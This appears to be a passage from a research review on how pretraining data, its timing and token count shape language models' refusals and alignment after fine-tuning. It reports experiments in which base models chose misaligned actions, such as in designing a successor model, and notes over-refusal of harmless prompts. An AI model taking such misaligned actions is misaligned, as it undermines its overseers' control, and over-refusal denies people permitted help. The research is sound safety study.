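The timing of safety text may matter as much as the amount. *Similar Models Learn Differently* showed an interaction between pretraining data and DPO in a Pythia experiment, but ran its main experiment on OLMo 2 1B. That experiment started from a checkpoint at 49 billion tokens, trained six copies on 500 million more tokens of different kinds of text, and gave them all the same SFT and DPO.

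After SFT, the copy with web text refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. DPO on general preference data then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web copy and 24.0 points for the safety copy. Mathematical text and a different selection of web text did not reduce the drop. Essays and guidelines about how AI should behave didn't either, even though they contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text. The safety text consisted largely of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them, so practice in judging harmful content may help more than repeated refusal phrases.

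The order of the training data clearly affected how much refusal fell during DPO. Two copies of a model were trained on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three benchmarks, refusal fell 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and 36 points in the copy trained on it first.

The result also held when the researchers replaced DPO with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers to arithmetic problems. The web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

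The safety copy also refused more harmless prompts on OR-Bench, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' responses were. The safety text did more to preserve a general tendency to refuse than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The effect shrinks as the safety text becomes a smaller share of all pretraining. With the same 500 million tokens of safety text, the gap between the copies was 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. At the earliest checkpoint, 50 million tokens had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. If the effect depends on the share, a Llama 3 model would need 15 to 150 billion tokens of such text at the end of pretraining to reach the 0.1 to 1% that had a clear effect here.

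*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a different result on timing. With ordinary decoding, refusals survived harmless fine-tuning best when safety data was introduced after about 20% of pretraining. Both results could hold, because this experiment varied when a continuing supply of safety data began, whereas the OLMo experiment moved a single block.

### Knowledge is not refusal

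A developer can also make a model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the token count the same. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, notes that all other settings were identical, so any difference beyond the randomness of training comes from the data.

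On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge complete answers without seeing a list of options. Their general knowledge hardly suffered. Even after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, they still knew less than the unfiltered model. But when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it.

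None of these experiments measures refusal, because the models had no chat training and answering a multiple-choice question differs from deciding whether to help someone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. That would explain why their filter succeeded while Maini and colleagues got a slightly worse result from safe text alone.

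The distinction affects how to interpret safety scores. Suppose a newer chat model tries to answer a question about pathogens but knows too little to be useful. On SORRY-Bench this counts as a refusal, even though the model was willing to answer. Filtering could therefore lower a generation's harmful compliance rate without changing how readily it refuses. Researchers can check for this by also testing what the model knows about the subject, as Dombrowski and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 and 3.3.

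### Pretraining text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied behavior rather than knowledge. They tested whether a model behaves worse after training on many accounts of AI systems behaving badly. They used the same model size and about the same number of tokens as O'Brien and colleagues, and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus, one on a corpus without most discussion of AI, and two on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems making harmful choices in one case and responsible choices in the other.

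Each test question presents a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not in questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text about AI | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
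|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra examples of misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra examples of aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

The examples of aligned AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations that the documents did not cover. The evidence that negative stories do harm is weaker. Scores of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% expected from random guessing, so they show little overall preference, and the extra negative examples made no difference on the textbook questions.

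All four models then received the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The model with extra negative examples had been worse than the unfiltered one before post-training but ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. They trained one model per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

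Adding the positive documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout (15.2% compared with 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training, without the prompt). This is further evidence that late data has a large influence.

The evaluation tests which of two actions a model chooses, not whether it refuses a user, so these models could in principle score well and still explain how to make a weapon. Their post-training included about 150,000 SFT examples on safety, mostly about misuse and toxicity, but the model trained on text about aligned AI made slightly more misaligned choices after post-training. Refusal and this kind of alignment may therefore respond to different data.

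### Varying only the number of tokens

Researchers can isolate token count by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during one pretraining run. The checkpoints have the same size and architecture, and their data usually come from the same mixture. If every checkpoint then gets identical post-training, the main remaining difference is how many tokens it was trained on. But the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, usually falls during a run, so early and late checkpoints differ in that too.

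*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo 1B pretrained on different numbers of tokens. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on the same instruction data, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a reasoning benchmark.

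Their explanation is that longer training makes parameters more sensitive to change. If $L(D)$ is the base model's error after $D$ tokens and $S(D)$ is the damage from a later modification of fixed strength, the error after the modification is

$$L_{\text{after}}(D) = L(D) + S(D)$$

As the number of pretraining tokens grows, $L$ falls and $S$ rises. Once $S$ rises faster than $L$ falls, further pretraining makes the final model worse. To test this without learning rates complicating the comparison, Springer and colleagues trained small models from scratch, decayed the learning rate to zero in each, and added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise harmed models more when they had been pretrained on more tokens.

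The decline did not appear in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. OLMo 1B's decline began at over 2,000 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 per parameter and Qwen2.5 7B on about 2,400. If this ratio determines when the decline starts, which nobody has established, recent small models are close to that point. One of the fine-tuning datasets, Anthropic-HH, contains preferences about harmlessness, but the reported tests measure general ability and answer quality, not refusal.

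*Similar Models Learn Differently* comes closest to testing how token count affects refusal, although its purpose was to study late pretraining data. It applied the same extra text, SFT and DPO to OLMo 2 1B checkpoints at 49 billion and 4 trillion tokens. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused after DPO, averaged over three benchmarks. The figures for the earlier checkpoint were calculated by subtracting the drop in refusals during DPO from the refusal rate after SFT.

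| Extra text before post-training | 49 billion tokens (%) | 4 trillion tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 57 | 85 |
| Safety text | 64 | 84 |

With web text, the model's refusal rate was 28 points higher after 80 times as much pretraining. The two columns may not use the same prompts, because the earlier figures exclude prompts that overlap with the safety text, but this could shift an average by at most about seven points. DPO also reduced the later checkpoint's refusal rate by less. The drop was at most 15 points, even if that checkpoint had refused everything after SFT, compared with 32 points for the earlier one.

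This result may be compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer-trained models are more fragile. They measured damage to abilities learned in pretraining, while the refusals here came mainly from SFT. A model could retain its SFT refusals better and still lose more of what it learned in pretraining.

Llama 3 was trained on more tokens than Llama 2 but refused fewer harmful requests on SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench. If more tokens increased refusals in Llama as they did in OLMo, other changes in the recipe outweighed that effect. The OLMo comparison is a poor guide to the size of the effect in Llama. Its early checkpoint was trained on fewer than 50 tokens per parameter and, after post-training, scored 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Llama 2 7B was trained on 286 tokens per parameter, and OLMo's entire gain could have come before that point. The paper also gives no false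 refusal rate for the later checkpoint, so some of the extra refusals may have been of harmless requests.

No published comparison at 7B or above appears to vary only the number of pretraining tokens and measure refusal. Such a comparison would not require new pretraining, because Springer and colleagues have already fine-tuned a series of public checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B. Running harmful and borderline prompts through models like these would show whether refusal changes with the number of tokens at that size.
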